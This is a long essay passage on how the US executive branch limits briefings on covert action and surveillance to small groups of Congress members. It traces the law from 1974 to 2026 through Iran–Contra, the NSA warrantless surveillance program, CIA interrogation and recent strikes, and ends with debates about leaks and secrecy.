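Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an agency is hiding a certain program. If investigators would find such a program 80 percent of the time, an unsuccessful search should lower her estimate to about 0.2 percent. If they would find it only 10 percent of the time, her estimate should fall only to about 0.9 percent. To judge which figure is closer to the truth, she would need to know how complete the investigators' access was, and she mostly has to take the agency's word for that.

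## Briefing eight members of Congress: the rules from 1974 to today

Special access programs mostly protect weapons and technology. Covert action has its own rules on which members of Congress must be told, and when. A covert action is a US government operation meant to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role, such as secretly arming a rebel group.

In the CIA's early decades, its directors told senior committee members about large covert actions around the time they began. A CIA paper on the agency's relations with Congress describes this as a courtesy, not a formal review. In 1970 President Nixon ordered the agency to keep Salvador Allende, a Marxist, from becoming president of Chile. Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a 2008 history of the CIA's dealings with Congress, found no record that the agency had told its congressional overseers about this effort. Four years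 later, Representative Michael Harrington read secret testimony about part of it and described the testimony to the press. The outcry led to the Hughes–Ryan amendment, which became law in December 1974.

### From eight committees to eight people

Hughes–Ryan required the president to approve each covert action by signing a "finding" that it was important to national security, and to give "timely notice" to the "appropriate committees". At first these were the armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs committees of each chamber, six in all. The number rose to eight when the Senate and House created intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977.

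A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recalled that the briefings were oral, often cursory, and given only to the chair, the ranking minority member and one or two staff, none of whom could tell the rest of the committee. If all eight committees worked this way, the briefings reached only 16 legislators.

Practice must have varied, though, because the CIA also briefed Senator Dick Clark, who led only a Foreign Relations subcommittee, on its aid to two factions in Angola's civil war. Clark went to Africa in August 1975 and learned that South Africa's apartheid government was helping one of those factions. He began to doubt what the agency had told him, and press reports raised similar questions. Congress passed his amendment cutting off the money, and President Ford signed it in February 1976. Snider calls this the first time Congress ended a covert action by denying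 it funds. Clark had effective control partly because he could check the briefing himself and his colleagues had read about Angola in the newspapers.

CIA officials considered reporting to eight committees unworkable and wanted to report only to the two new intelligence committees. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 made that change. It also let the president limit advance notice of the most sensitive operations to eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight.

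The option of briefing only eight members came out of the Iran hostage crisis. President Carter did not tell any committee about two operations to get Americans out of Iran until they were over. One rescued six people hiding with Canadian diplomats, and the other ended in a fatal aircraft collision in the desert. Most members of the intelligence committees said they understood why he hadn't told them. But Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, took Carter's silence as a sign of distrust and suggested telling a smaller group next time, "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know.

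Bayh thought the option to brief only eight legislators widened control, because he was comparing it with briefing none. But a president who would otherwise have briefed two full committees could use it to inform fewer legislators. By 1985 the committees were complaining that the CIA overused the option.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013), the act's sponsors said in the Senate debate that they expected the eight members to decide when the full committees should hear more. They did not put this in the law.

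### Iran–Contra: when even the eight did not know

In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in the Middle East. The CIA helped transport a shipment of missiles in November 1985. Its deputy director, John McMahon, learned of this afterwards and insisted on a presidential finding. On December 5 Reagan signed one that approved the shipment retroactively, and he ordered the agency in it not to notify the intelligence committees because he feared that they would object and that the news would leak. In January 1986 he signed a second finding, in which he authorized further help and again told the CIA's director to wait for his permission before informing the committees.

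Reagan briefed the congressional leaders on November 12, 1986, nine days after a Lebanese magazine had exposed the arms sales to Iran and eleven months after the first presidential finding on them. Investigators then discovered that National Security Council staff had used profits from the sales to supply the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, when Congress had banned such aid.

Both intelligence committees had noticed that the contras were getting weapons. In 1985 and 1986 they repeatedly asked whether the United States was responsible, and officials denied it. Snider describes CIA officers who knew something about the supply effort, also had to brief the committees, and tried to learn as little as possible about it. One compared his position to being trapped in a "giant nutcracker". False answers and Reagan's order not to notify the committees explain their ignorance much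 better than hierarchy does, because the committees had authority over the money and had asked the right question.

The Justice Department argued in December 1986 that the law gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify Congress. The committees disagreed and tried for four years to require notice within 48 hours of every finding. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush refused, saying a fixed deadline was too rigid.

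The 1991 law that ended the dispute still uses the phrase "in a timely fashion". Bush wrote to the committees that when he did not give advance notice, he expected to give notice "within a few days", and that any longer delay would rest on his constitutional powers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence agreed in its report on the bill, *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991), that "in a timely fashion" meant "a few days", but conceded that only the courts could decide whether the Constitution let a president wait longer. So a president who claims that power can probably keep an operation from Congress for some time before anyone settles the matter.

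Other parts of the 1991 law were firmer. Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* notes that the law repealed Hughes–Ryan, gave covert action its first statutory definition and required written findings. A finding can no longer approve something that has already happened, so Reagan's first finding would now be illegal. In an emergency the president may approve an action orally, but must record the decision at the time and issue a written finding within 48 hours, a deadline that does not apply to notifying Congress.

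### The current test

The current rules are in section 3093 of title 50, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. Normally the president must report a finding in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation begins. The president may limit this report to the Gang of Eight after determining that it is "essential" to do so "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The eight are

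- the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees;
- the Speaker and minority leader of the House;
- the majority and minority leaders of the Senate.

The president can add other congressional leaders. The president alone decides whether the test is met, and the section lets nobody overrule that decision. When Congress revised the law in 1991, its negotiators wrote down two expectations that are not in the statute: that limited notice was for operations of such "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know, and that the executive branch would be just as strict with its own officials.

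In 2009 the House intelligence committee tried to let the committees themselves decide when to restrict a briefing. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and in 2010 Congress adopted milder changes from the Senate. Since then, a president who limits notice has had to

- give the eight written reasons;
- tell every member of the two committees that a limited notice exists and describe it in general terms;
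- within 180 days, either open the finding to all the committees' members or give the eight new written reasons for keeping it closed;
- keep a record of which legislators received the finding and when.

These changes make the secret shallower, in Pozen's sense, because the other committee members at least know there is something to ask about. But the president can renew the restriction every 180 days indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service says the reasons for each renewal go to all committee members, but the statute guarantees them only to the eight.

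Congressional sources also disagree about whether a president can start an operation first and then tell only the eight. The Congressional Research Service thinks a president who gives the eight no advance notice must later inform the full committees. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote in 1991 that the president could limit notice to the eight either before or after the operation started. Under the committee's reading, the other committee members might not see the finding for as long as the president kept renewing the restriction.

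### The Gang of Four

The Gang of Four consists of the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees, without the four party leaders. It is mostly briefed on sensitive intelligence activities other than covert action, such as a new way of collecting communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), these briefings are based on custom, not on a statute or the committees' rules. The committees have accepted them when the executive branch thinks that telling every member would risk disclosure.

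| Procedure | Who hears | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notice of covert action | Both intelligence committees (36 members in 2008) | Before it begins | Statute |
| Gang of Eight | 8 leaders | Normally before it begins | Statute |
| No advance notice | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion" | Statute |
| Gang of Four | 4 committee leaders | Varies | Custom |

The division between Gang of Eight and Gang of Four briefings is not strict. In 1991 Congress removed the eight-member option for activities other than covert action, but administrations still brief the eight on some of them. In March 1986 CIA director William Casey told only the four committee leaders and their staff directors about part of a covert action, Reagan's approval of Stinger antiaircraft missiles for Afghan rebels.

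The choice of procedure matters because the 2010 requirements apply only to covert action. A president who tells four people about a collection program does not have to give written reasons under section 3093 or reconsider after 180 days.

### What happens in a briefing

A limited briefing is usually a conversation in a secure room. Officials describe the program, the members ask whatever questions occur to them, and the officials take their papers away. For a covert action, each intelligence committee's chair must also receive a signed copy of the finding. Staff usually do not attend, though a staff director occasionally does. In 2006 Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained to President George W. Bush about briefings on a surveillance program. She said that members could not take notes, consult their lawyers "or even discuss the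 issues raised with their committee colleagues".

Section 3093 contains none of these prohibitions. Congress had expected each committee to write its own procedures, but as of 2013 the committees' rules did not seem to address Gang of Eight briefings. The Congressional Research Service, citing members who took part, reports that the procedures in use seem to have come from the executive branch.

The lack of staff matters more for some questions than for others. Snider points out that whether the United States should interfere in another country is largely a political judgment, which experienced politicians can make without mastering technical data. A party leader can foresee how voters would react if the operation became public. But members usually rely on staff to find out whether the plan will work, what it will cost and whether the foreign partners are reliable. In a limited briefing,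 the only people who can answer those questions may be the officials proposing the operation.

### What a member who objects can do

Congress has no veto over covert action. Senator Howard Baker made sure of this in 1980 by adding a provision that the committees' approval is not required. A briefed member who thinks an operation is a mistake therefore has to rely on leverage:

- She can complain to the president. Representative Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who led his party on the House intelligence committee, said he had done this at least once with George W. Bush and got a policy changed. It can work quickly, but only if the president wants her support or finds her argument convincing.
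- She can try to get the other briefed leaders to object with her. A president would have to think carefully before ignoring all of them, because the administration will want congressional support if the operation fails or becomes public. This is probably the best chance of changing a plan before it starts.
- She can ask the president to inform the full committees, which would give her access to more votes and expertise. But the statute leaves this decision to the president, so by itself the request gives her little control.
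- She can go after the money. The CIA can start an operation from a contingency fund without asking Congress to approve that particular use, but it generally needs Congress to refill the fund each year. If Congress denies money for an activity, the agency may not spend other funds on it. This is the strongest formal power on the list. It is also slow, and she would have to win the votes of colleagues who may not know what they are voting on.
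- She can reveal the operation on the floor of Congress, where the Constitution protects what members say. This could end an operation that depends on surprise, but it could also get people killed. The threat alone may not be enough. By CIA director Richard Helms's account, Senator William Fulbright warned him in 1970 that if the agency interfered in Chile's election he would "get up on the Senate floor and blow the operation". The agency interfered anyway.

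A full committee can put more pressure on a president than one leader briefed alone. In 1988 Reagan signed a finding to remove Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, by force if necessary. The Senate intelligence committee voted 13 to 1 to ask him to withdraw it. The administration thought the committee was overreacting, but promised to warn Noriega if it learned that groups it was working with planned to assassinate him. A committee leader briefed alone could have made the same request, but without the 12 other votes.

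In 1989 the next administration told the committee that it no longer considered itself bound by the promise, and the committee did not insist. When a coup attempt by Panamanian officers failed that October, National Security Advisor Brent Scowcroft publicly blamed the committee for having held the administration back. David Boren, its chair, replied that the committee had provided all the money and authority requested for Panama.

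### Arguments about limited notice

According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of limited notice say that it protects the most sensitive operations while still involving Congress. Wider briefings have leaked. In November 1975 the CIA's director told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in closed session about arms for Angola, and his testimony reached the *New York Times* the next day. But the Iran arms sales were kept from Congress and still became public, through a magazine in Lebanon.

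The added risk also depends on how many officials already know. In a hypothetical case where 400 officials know about an operation, briefing the 32 committee members outside the Gang of Eight increases the number of people who know by about 8 percent. If only 20 officials know, the same briefing more than doubles the number. In 1991, the negotiators expected the executive branch to be equally strict with its own staff. Whether it is that strict is therefore a good test of whether a limit on briefings is justified, although politicians may be more likely than officials to leak.

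Supporters also say that briefed members can take their concerns directly to the president or use Congress's control of spending. Critics answer that members get too little information to oversee programs properly. Both can be right. Hoekstra got a policy changed, but a member who cannot consult an expert may not know when to object.

Another complaint is that officials have briefed members without giving them a chance to approve or disapprove. The law does not require their approval, but Congress still wanted to be heard. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote in 1991 that advance notice exists mainly so that the committees can advise the president, and that this advice has to replace the public debate that usually precedes a major foreign policy decision. A briefing just before the operation starts leaves too little time for that advice, even if all eight leaders attend.

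Critics also say that presidents use limited notice too often. Snider found that limited notices made up a larger share of notifications after the Cold War, and suggests this is because operations against terrorists and drug traffickers more often put lives and sensitive sources at risk. Those risks may justify the increase, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they do. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service still considered it unclear whether presidents had used the procedure only for highly sensitive covert actions, whether they had always explained their reasons, and whether the eight members had ever decided to tell the full committees.

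## Limited briefings in practice, 2001–2026

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government started two secret programs that official investigators later examined in detail. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, collected calls, emails and records without court orders. In the other, the CIA held and interrogated suspected terrorists in secret prisons. At first, only a few leaders in Congress heard about either program.

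### The NSA's access list

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept communications entering or leaving the United States if one party seemed linked to al-Qaeda. The agency also collected metadata in bulk (records of which telephone numbers and internet addresses had been in contact). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required an order from a special court for surveillance inside the country. Bush renewed his authorization about every 45 days until the end of 2006.

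President George W. Bush personally decided whether to admit anyone who did not work on the surveillance program's operations, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009). The classified version (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009), which the government released with redactions in 2015, adds that NSA director Michael Hayden needed White House approval to clear members of Congress, judges and his own inspector general, who was not cleared until August 2002.

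The list still grew quickly. A working draft from March 2009 by the NSA Office of the Inspector General counts more than 190 people cleared in the first 30 days, over 500 by June 2002 and 3,033 by January 2007:

| Where they worked | People cleared by January 2007 |
|---|---|
| NSA | 1,936 |
| FBI | 467 |
| CIA | 460 |
| Justice Department, without the FBI | 64 |
| Congress | 60 |
| White House | 14 |
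| Surveillance court | 14 |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 13 |
| Rest of the Defense Department | 5 |

About 94 percent of the people briefed on the program worked for the three agencies that ran it or used its results. Few people who might have questioned the program were briefed, and most of them learned of it late.

### One lawyer's opinion

Until May 2003, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI had access to the program: Attorney General John Ashcroft; James Baker, whose office took surveillance applications to the court; and John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Baker got access only after he came across "strange, unattributed" language that hinted at the program. Ashcroft approved Bush's first authorization the day he learned of it. Yoo finished his first opinion specifically on the program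 four weeks later.

Lawyers in Yoo's office normally check one another's opinions, but none of his colleagues could check this one. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned of the program from the news. Ashcroft asked the White House to let his deputy and chief of staff into the program, but it did not.

Yoo argued that Congress could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. He did not mention that FISA allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also left out the leading Supreme Court case on the limits of presidential power and described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately.

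The NSA's own lawyers could not see the opinion. When general counsel Robert Deitz asked for it, the vice president's counsel, David Addington, refused but read him a few paragraphs over the telephone. Addington refused the agency's inspector general too, in December 2003. The inspector general believed he could judge the program's legality without it, but called the secrecy "odd". Most of the NSA's operations staff could not read Bush's authorization either, and the inspector general found that this was a main reason the authorization was violated twice early on.

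The presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about the program. Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who took over that post in May 2002, was allowed to read, but not keep, a letter from Yoo about the legal theory. Nobody brought a case about the program before her, so she never ruled on whether it was legal and had little power to change it. She did protect her court from the program by requiring the government to remove information obtained through it from warrant applications. She also asked, without success, for more judges to be cleared.

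### Rockefeller's letter

Hayden and White House officials first briefed the Gang of Four, the leaders of the two intelligence committees, on October 25, 2001. The two leaders of the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee learned of the program in December. By mid-March 2004, at least 13 legislators knew about it, judging from a partly redacted timeline by the NSA Office of the Inspector General.

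One of them was Jay Rockefeller, who became the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee in January 2003. On July 17 that year, after a briefing, he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter, which Emptywheel's *Jane Harman v Jello Jay compare and contrast* (2008) reproduces. Rockefeller wrote that because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

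Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the press had revealed the program (UPI 2005). The committee's Republican chair, Pat Roberts, replied that he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. Rockefeller insisted that he had raised concerns from the first day. Hayden later told investigators that no legislator had ever suggested stopping the program. The letter is consistent with Hayden's account, since Rockefeller wrote that he could not tell whether the program should continue and did not ask Cheney to stop it.

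Telephone and internet companies had more leverage than Rockefeller because the NSA needed access to their networks and told them that participation was voluntary. The agency approached at least seven companies. Three agreed within days, a fourth gave a little help, and two declined, one of them over fears of liability. The NSA gave up on the seventh when the company's general counsel wanted to consult an outside lawyer, because the agency thought telling another person was too risky.

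### The confrontation of March 2004

When Yoo left in May 2003, the White House chose another Justice Department lawyer, Patrick Philbin, to advise Ashcroft on the program. Philbin persuaded Addington to give Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, access to the program. The two men found the gaps in Yoo's opinions and began telling the White House about them in December. Goldsmith also sought access for James Comey, the new deputy attorney general. Addington and White House counsel Alberto Gonzales resisted but agreed in late January 2004.

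By early March the three lawyers had concluded they could find no legal basis for part of the program. The NSA's inspector general identifies that part as the bulk collection of internet metadata. Ashcroft agreed with them on March 4, but fell seriously ill hours later, leaving Comey as acting attorney general. Bush's authorization was due to expire on March 11.

- **March 9:** Cheney warned Comey that he would put "thousands" of lives at risk by refusing to approve a renewal. Comey still refused.
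- **March 10, afternoon:** Cheney and other officials told the Gang of Eight about the dispute. They did not invite anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales said the consensus was to continue. Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle later denied that there had been one.
- **March 10, evening:** Gonzales and the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room for his signature. Ashcroft told them that Comey was the attorney general.
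- **March 11:** Bush renewed the program with Gonzales's approval in place of the attorney general's.
- **March 12:** Comey and FBI director Robert Mueller met Bush separately. Both had drafted letters of resignation, and Mueller told Bush that he might resign. Several other officials were considering it too.

Bush gave way on March 17, and the NSA stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata on March 26. Comey got the impression from his meeting with Bush that White House staff had not fully told the president about the Justice Department's concerns, so Bush may not have known how serious the legal objections were. Ashcroft wrote in May that he had a mistaken impression of what the NSA was doing when he approved earlier authorizations, so the access limits had also weakened the attorney general.

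The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the White House's limits on access had undermined the department's legal review. The case resembles Pozen's imagined assassination plot, in which adding a few Justice Department lawyers to the access list leads to objections. Hundreds of people at the NSA already had access, but adding a few lawyers changed the program more than all of them had. The law did not require the attorney general's signature, so the lawyers' strongest leverage was probably the threat of resignations that would have been hard to explain to the public.

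When Hayden decided to continue the program without the attorney general's signature, he cited the support of the Gang of Eight, whom he had briefed the day before. His other reasons were that he knew the program's value and that NSA lawyers considered it legal.

The surveillance itself changed only modestly. On July 14, after a 110-day break, the surveillance court allowed the NSA to resume collecting internet metadata with essentially the same authority, but it specified which data links the agency could use and limited how many people could see the data.

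### After the newspapers reported it

The *New York Times* revealed part of the program on December 16, 2005. The NSA briefed the rest of the surveillance court in January 2006 and 31 members of the two intelligence committees that May. Officials had held 17 briefings for Congress in the more than four years before the story, and they held about 32 in the 13 months after it.

Publicity also led one company that had been handing over telephone records on the president's authority to want a court order compelling it to do so. The court issued that order in May 2006, and by January 2007 court orders covered everything that remained of the program. Congress then passed laws in 2007 and 2008, the second of which gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the program he had acknowledged.

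Congress would therefore probably have approved much of this surveillance in 2001 if Bush had asked. But a public debate might have led al-Qaeda members to change how they communicated, and many intelligence officials thought FISA's procedures were too slow for the emergency. The secrecy also made the program less useful. CIA officials complained that too few working-level analysts had access, and FBI agents often received leads with too little detail to judge them. The inspectors general found that the program had helped some investigations but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

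### CIA detention and interrogation, 2002–2009

From 2002 the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad. It subjected at least 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, which included waterboarding and long periods without sleep. The most detailed official account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Study on the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), which grew out of an inquiry into the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, said in a speech reprinted in the *Congressional Record* that a classified report of 6,700 pages backed the 500-page public summary (*Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, 2014).

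The committee reconstructed when senior people learned about the techniques:

| Who | When the CIA briefed them |
|---|---|
| Leaders of the Senate intelligence committee | September 2002, after the CIA had begun using the techniques |
| Secretaries of state and defense | September 2003 |
| President Bush | April 2006, according to CIA records |
| Full Senate intelligence committee | September 6, 2006 |

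The White House told the CIA not to brief Colin Powell and Donald Rumsfeld on the details, so the two cabinet secretaries waited a year to learn them. By April 2006, the CIA had already used its interrogation techniques on 38 of the 39 detainees. According to a summary of the findings published by eNews Park Forest, the full Senate Intelligence Committee was told about the program only hours before Bush announced it to the public.

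The briefings were often wrong as well as late. The committee found that the CIA's own records contradicted its claims, including some made to the president, that the techniques had stopped plots and led to the capture of terrorists. The agency also repeatedly gave the Justice Department inaccurate information about the techniques and the conditions in its prisons, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Read the Senate committee's summary on CIA interrogation and detention* (2015). The department's lawyers relied on the CIA's information when they judged whether the techniques were legal.

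The CIA published a reply, which the Los Angeles Times' *Senate committee report on CIA interrogations* lists beside the study. The agency admitted serious mistakes in running the program and some inaccurate statements, but denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled anyone. It maintained that interrogating these detainees had produced intelligence that saved lives. Its director, John Brennan, added that nobody could know whether the techniques had been necessary to get that intelligence.

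The agency also pointed out that its records of briefings for Bush were incomplete. Bush wrote in his memoir that he discussed the techniques with the CIA's director in 2002 and approved them. If he remembered correctly, Bush knew about the program, and his White House decided to keep it from two members of his cabinet.

Republicans on the committee thought the study was biased. According to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), they cited Brennan's earlier remark that it read like a "prosecutor's brief". The committee's staff worked from millions of pages of documents and did not conduct their own interviews with CIA officers. The lack of interviews is a weakness in judging what someone intended or said in a meeting, but it matters less in judging claims that the CIA's own cables contradict.

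### Where the pressure came from

Justice Department lawyers changed the NSA program before the public knew about it, but they did much less to restrain the CIA's interrogations. In 2004 Goldsmith withdrew one of the main legal opinions supporting them, but his successors wrote new ones that allowed the techniques. The lawyers had examined how the NSA program worked, whereas they relied on the CIA's descriptions of the interrogations.

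Most of the pressure on the CIA program came from people and institutions outside the access list. The *Washington Post* reported on the secret prisons in November 2005, and some host countries became less willing to help. In June 2006 the Supreme Court held that a basic protection of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. The Senate committee concluded that the program had effectively ended by 2006 because of press disclosures, reduced foreign cooperation, and legal and oversight concerns.

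Opponents of the CIA's interrogation program gained a majority in Congress because more members had learned about it. In early 2008 Congress passed a bill limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual. President Bush vetoed it, and the opponents lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. The limit took effect only when President Obama ordered it in January 2009.

No major change to either program clearly came from a briefing limited to a few legislators. Hoekstra privately persuaded Bush to change a policy, and other private objections may have had effects that left no record. But Rockefeller's letter and the meeting of March 10, 2004, are the best-documented attempts to involve such a small group in the surveillance program, and neither restrained it.

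### Iran and Venezuela, 2025–2026

Airstrikes and invasions are usually not covert actions, because the government does not plan to hide its role. The rules on presidential findings and the Gang of Eight therefore do not govern them. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and normally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents have often told the Gang of Eight about open military operations in advance anyway. In 2025 and 2026 President Trump's administration did this inconsistently:

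| Operation | Members of the eight told beforehand |
|---|---|
| Strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, June 21, 2025 | At least three |
| Raid in Venezuela, January 3, 2026 | Apparently none |
| War with Iran, from February 28, 2026 | All eight, about possible action; seven again just before the attack |

Before the June 2025 strikes on Iran, the Trump administration told House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, both Republicans. It also called Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, according to a corrected CNN story by Ferris and Rimmer, *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats*. The White House said it could not reach House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, according to NewsNation's *White House says it tried reaching Dem leaders before Iran strike*.

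Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said he had learned of the strikes from Trump's social media post. His Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, reportedly received no notice either. Two days later, Jeffries said that the party leaders had received only "courtesy calls" and that the Gang of Eight had still not been briefed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hakeem Jeffries says ‘Gang of Eight’ has yet to be briefed*.

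PolitiFact's *Did Trump violate War Powers Act by bombing Iran* called informing only one party's leaders a break with longstanding precedent. It appeared before CNN's correction about Schumer was widely known, and the legal rule it quoted covers covert action. But leaving out the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees kept the legislators best prepared to question the intelligence behind the strikes from doing so in time. The White House answered that Trump had the authority to order the strikes.

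In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had called members of Congress immediately afterwards. According to the Washington Times (2026), he said the White House had not told Congress beforehand because it feared leaks and regarded the raid as law enforcement. He added that the raid depended on conditions that officials checked night after night, so they could not call legislators and tell them it might happen "at some point in the next 15 days". In his *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2026), he described an operation against "two indicted fugitives" and denied that there was a war.

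Rubio's argument about timing has some force, since a leak could have let Maduro move or put the troops in danger. But it does not explain why the administration could not have told a few leaders its general aim. Himes (2026) said that Rubio had repeatedly told Congress that the administration did not intend to force a change of government. If so, legislators were worse off than if they had heard nothing, because they had less reason to prepare an objection.

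After the raid, some senators tried to require Trump to get approval for further military action in Venezuela. Two Republicans, Todd Young and Josh Hawley, first supported the measure. They changed their votes when the administration assured them that it planned no more military action and that Trump would come to Congress first if this changed, according to Fox News' *Rubio warns force is on the table as Trump presses plan* (2026). The measure failed. The two senators could use their votes to obtain this promise because the operation was now public.

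Eight weeks after the raid, the United States and Israel attacked Iran in a much larger operation. OPB's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026) describes its aim as overthrowing the government. This time Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight several days ahead, according to Johnson's account in The Center Square. Shortly before the attack, Rubio called all eight and reached seven, according to a White House statement quoted in Mediaite's *WH Says ‘Gang of Eight’ Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes*.

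The administration could therefore give the eight advance notice of a major attack when it chose to, although a raid to seize one man may depend more on surprise. The earlier briefing gave the leaders a few days to object privately. But the Constitution gives the power to declare war to Congress as a whole, and the eight could not organize a vote on a secret plan. Even the armed services committees, which oversee the military, were told only after the strikes had begun, according to a State Department official cited in a summary by the news aggregator Particle News.

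## Whether leaks and dissent keep secret programs in check

Briefings to a few legislators barely changed the NSA's surveillance program, but the newspaper story of December 2005 got more of Congress and the courts involved. A second disclosure had larger effects. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a huge collection of classified documents, which revealed that the agency was still collecting records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls under the secret court orders that had begun in 2006.

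The surveillance court had kept renewing those orders, and Congress had extended the law behind them. In 2014 a federal privacy board concluded that the law did not authorize the program, and in 2015 Congress voted to end it. Both acted without new powers over the program, which suggests that secrecy had limited who controlled it. Secrecy was not the only reason control had stayed limited, since the intelligence committees had known about the program for years and most of their members supported it.

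### Judging a policy that has to stay secret

Before either disclosure, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that citizens cannot judge a policy that works only if they do not know about it. For example, a government that announced a hostage rescue so that voters could debate it would have to call off the rescue.

Elections do not solve the problem because, as *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* points out, they check leaders only if voters and rival candidates have the information to judge a leader's performance. Citizens can still debate general rules, such as when a president may brief only eight legislators, but officials may interpret a public rule in secret. The law behind the telephone program let the government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and few readers would have guessed that this could mean almost everyone's records.

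Mokrosinska argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that necessity alone does not make secrecy legitimate in a democracy, though defenders of a secret policy often say that it is necessary.

The political scientist Michael Colaresi is more optimistic. He argues that a democracy can keep a secret while it matters and still hold leaders to account later, if legislators, courts and the press have real power to investigate. The prospect of an investigation gives leaders a reason to behave and citizens a reason to trust them in the meantime. On this view, oversight after the fact can make a country more secure, because the public will support policies that it cannot yet inspect.

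Investigators who arrive after a program has ended cannot control it, so Colaresi's argument depends on leaders worrying in advance about being investigated. The CIA's interrogation program shows how weak that worry can be. The agency destroyed its videotapes, and the Senate committee published its summary eight years after the program had effectively ended, long after Bush had left office.

Oona Hathaway (2021), a Yale law professor who has worked at the Pentagon, proposes in *Secrecy's End* that almost all classified information be declassified sooner, after ten years. The exceptions would be Restricted Data and the identities of living intelligence informants. To keep anything else secret for longer, an agency would have to convince an independent board whose members included historians and journalists. She would also let people accused of leaking defend themselves by showing that the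 disclosure served the public interest.

Hathaway's strongest argument is that openness and security mostly do not conflict. For example, officials in a compartment about one country may be unable to ask the government's own regional experts how neighboring countries would react to an operation. A former official told her that CIA director William Casey once lowered the classification of about 80 percent of satellite imagery to Secret so that more of the military could use it, and that "nothing bad happened that we know of". That is encouraging, but an adversary who had learned something from the images would probably not have revealed it.

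Ten years would be too short for some secrets. Documents from before the F-117's first flight in 1981 would have been due for release by 1991, when the Air Force used the aircraft against Baghdad, so the board would have had to grant an extension. Ten years is also too late to change the course of most programs. Hathaway's declassification rule, like Colaresi's, would mainly work by making officials think about what people will eventually read.

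### Lawyers, inspectors and reporters

Jack Goldsmith, who challenged the NSA program from inside the Justice Department in 2004, thinks the existing checks worked much better than critics believe. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he draws on more than 80 interviews to argue that Congress and the courts pushed back harder after 2001 than in earlier wars, with help from the press and a large network of lawyers, investigators and auditors inside and outside the government. By 2009 these groups had forced changes to almost all of Bush's counterterrorism policies, which Goldsmith says is why Obama kept so many of them.

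The examples in Harvard Law School's *A Harmonious System of Mutual Frustration* include lawsuits on behalf of Guantánamo Bay prisoners that reached the Supreme Court, and inspectors general who made government practices more transparent. Goldsmith admits that the system can also obstruct justified action and lead to harmful disclosures.

Mortenson (2014), in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, defends Goldsmith against the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who hold that only politics restrains presidents. Mortenson argues that law restrains them too, because Americans, including officials, care about obeying it. The threatened resignations of March 2004 fit his argument well, since the officials stood to gain little politically by leaving.

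But an official can object to an illegal program only if he knows about it. Apart from the Justice Department's revolt, much of the pressure Goldsmith describes came after reporters had revealed the secret prisons and the surveillance. His book appeared 15 months before Snowden's disclosures. At that point judges, inspectors general and congressional committees were watching the telephone program, and it was still running at full scale.

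*An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency* criticizes Goldsmith's picture of the watchdogs as "rosy" and his idea of accountability as thin, noting that senior officials went unpunished for torture. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a check. Goldsmith is right that policies changed, but the people who had made them usually faced no legal consequences.

### Leakers who answer to nobody

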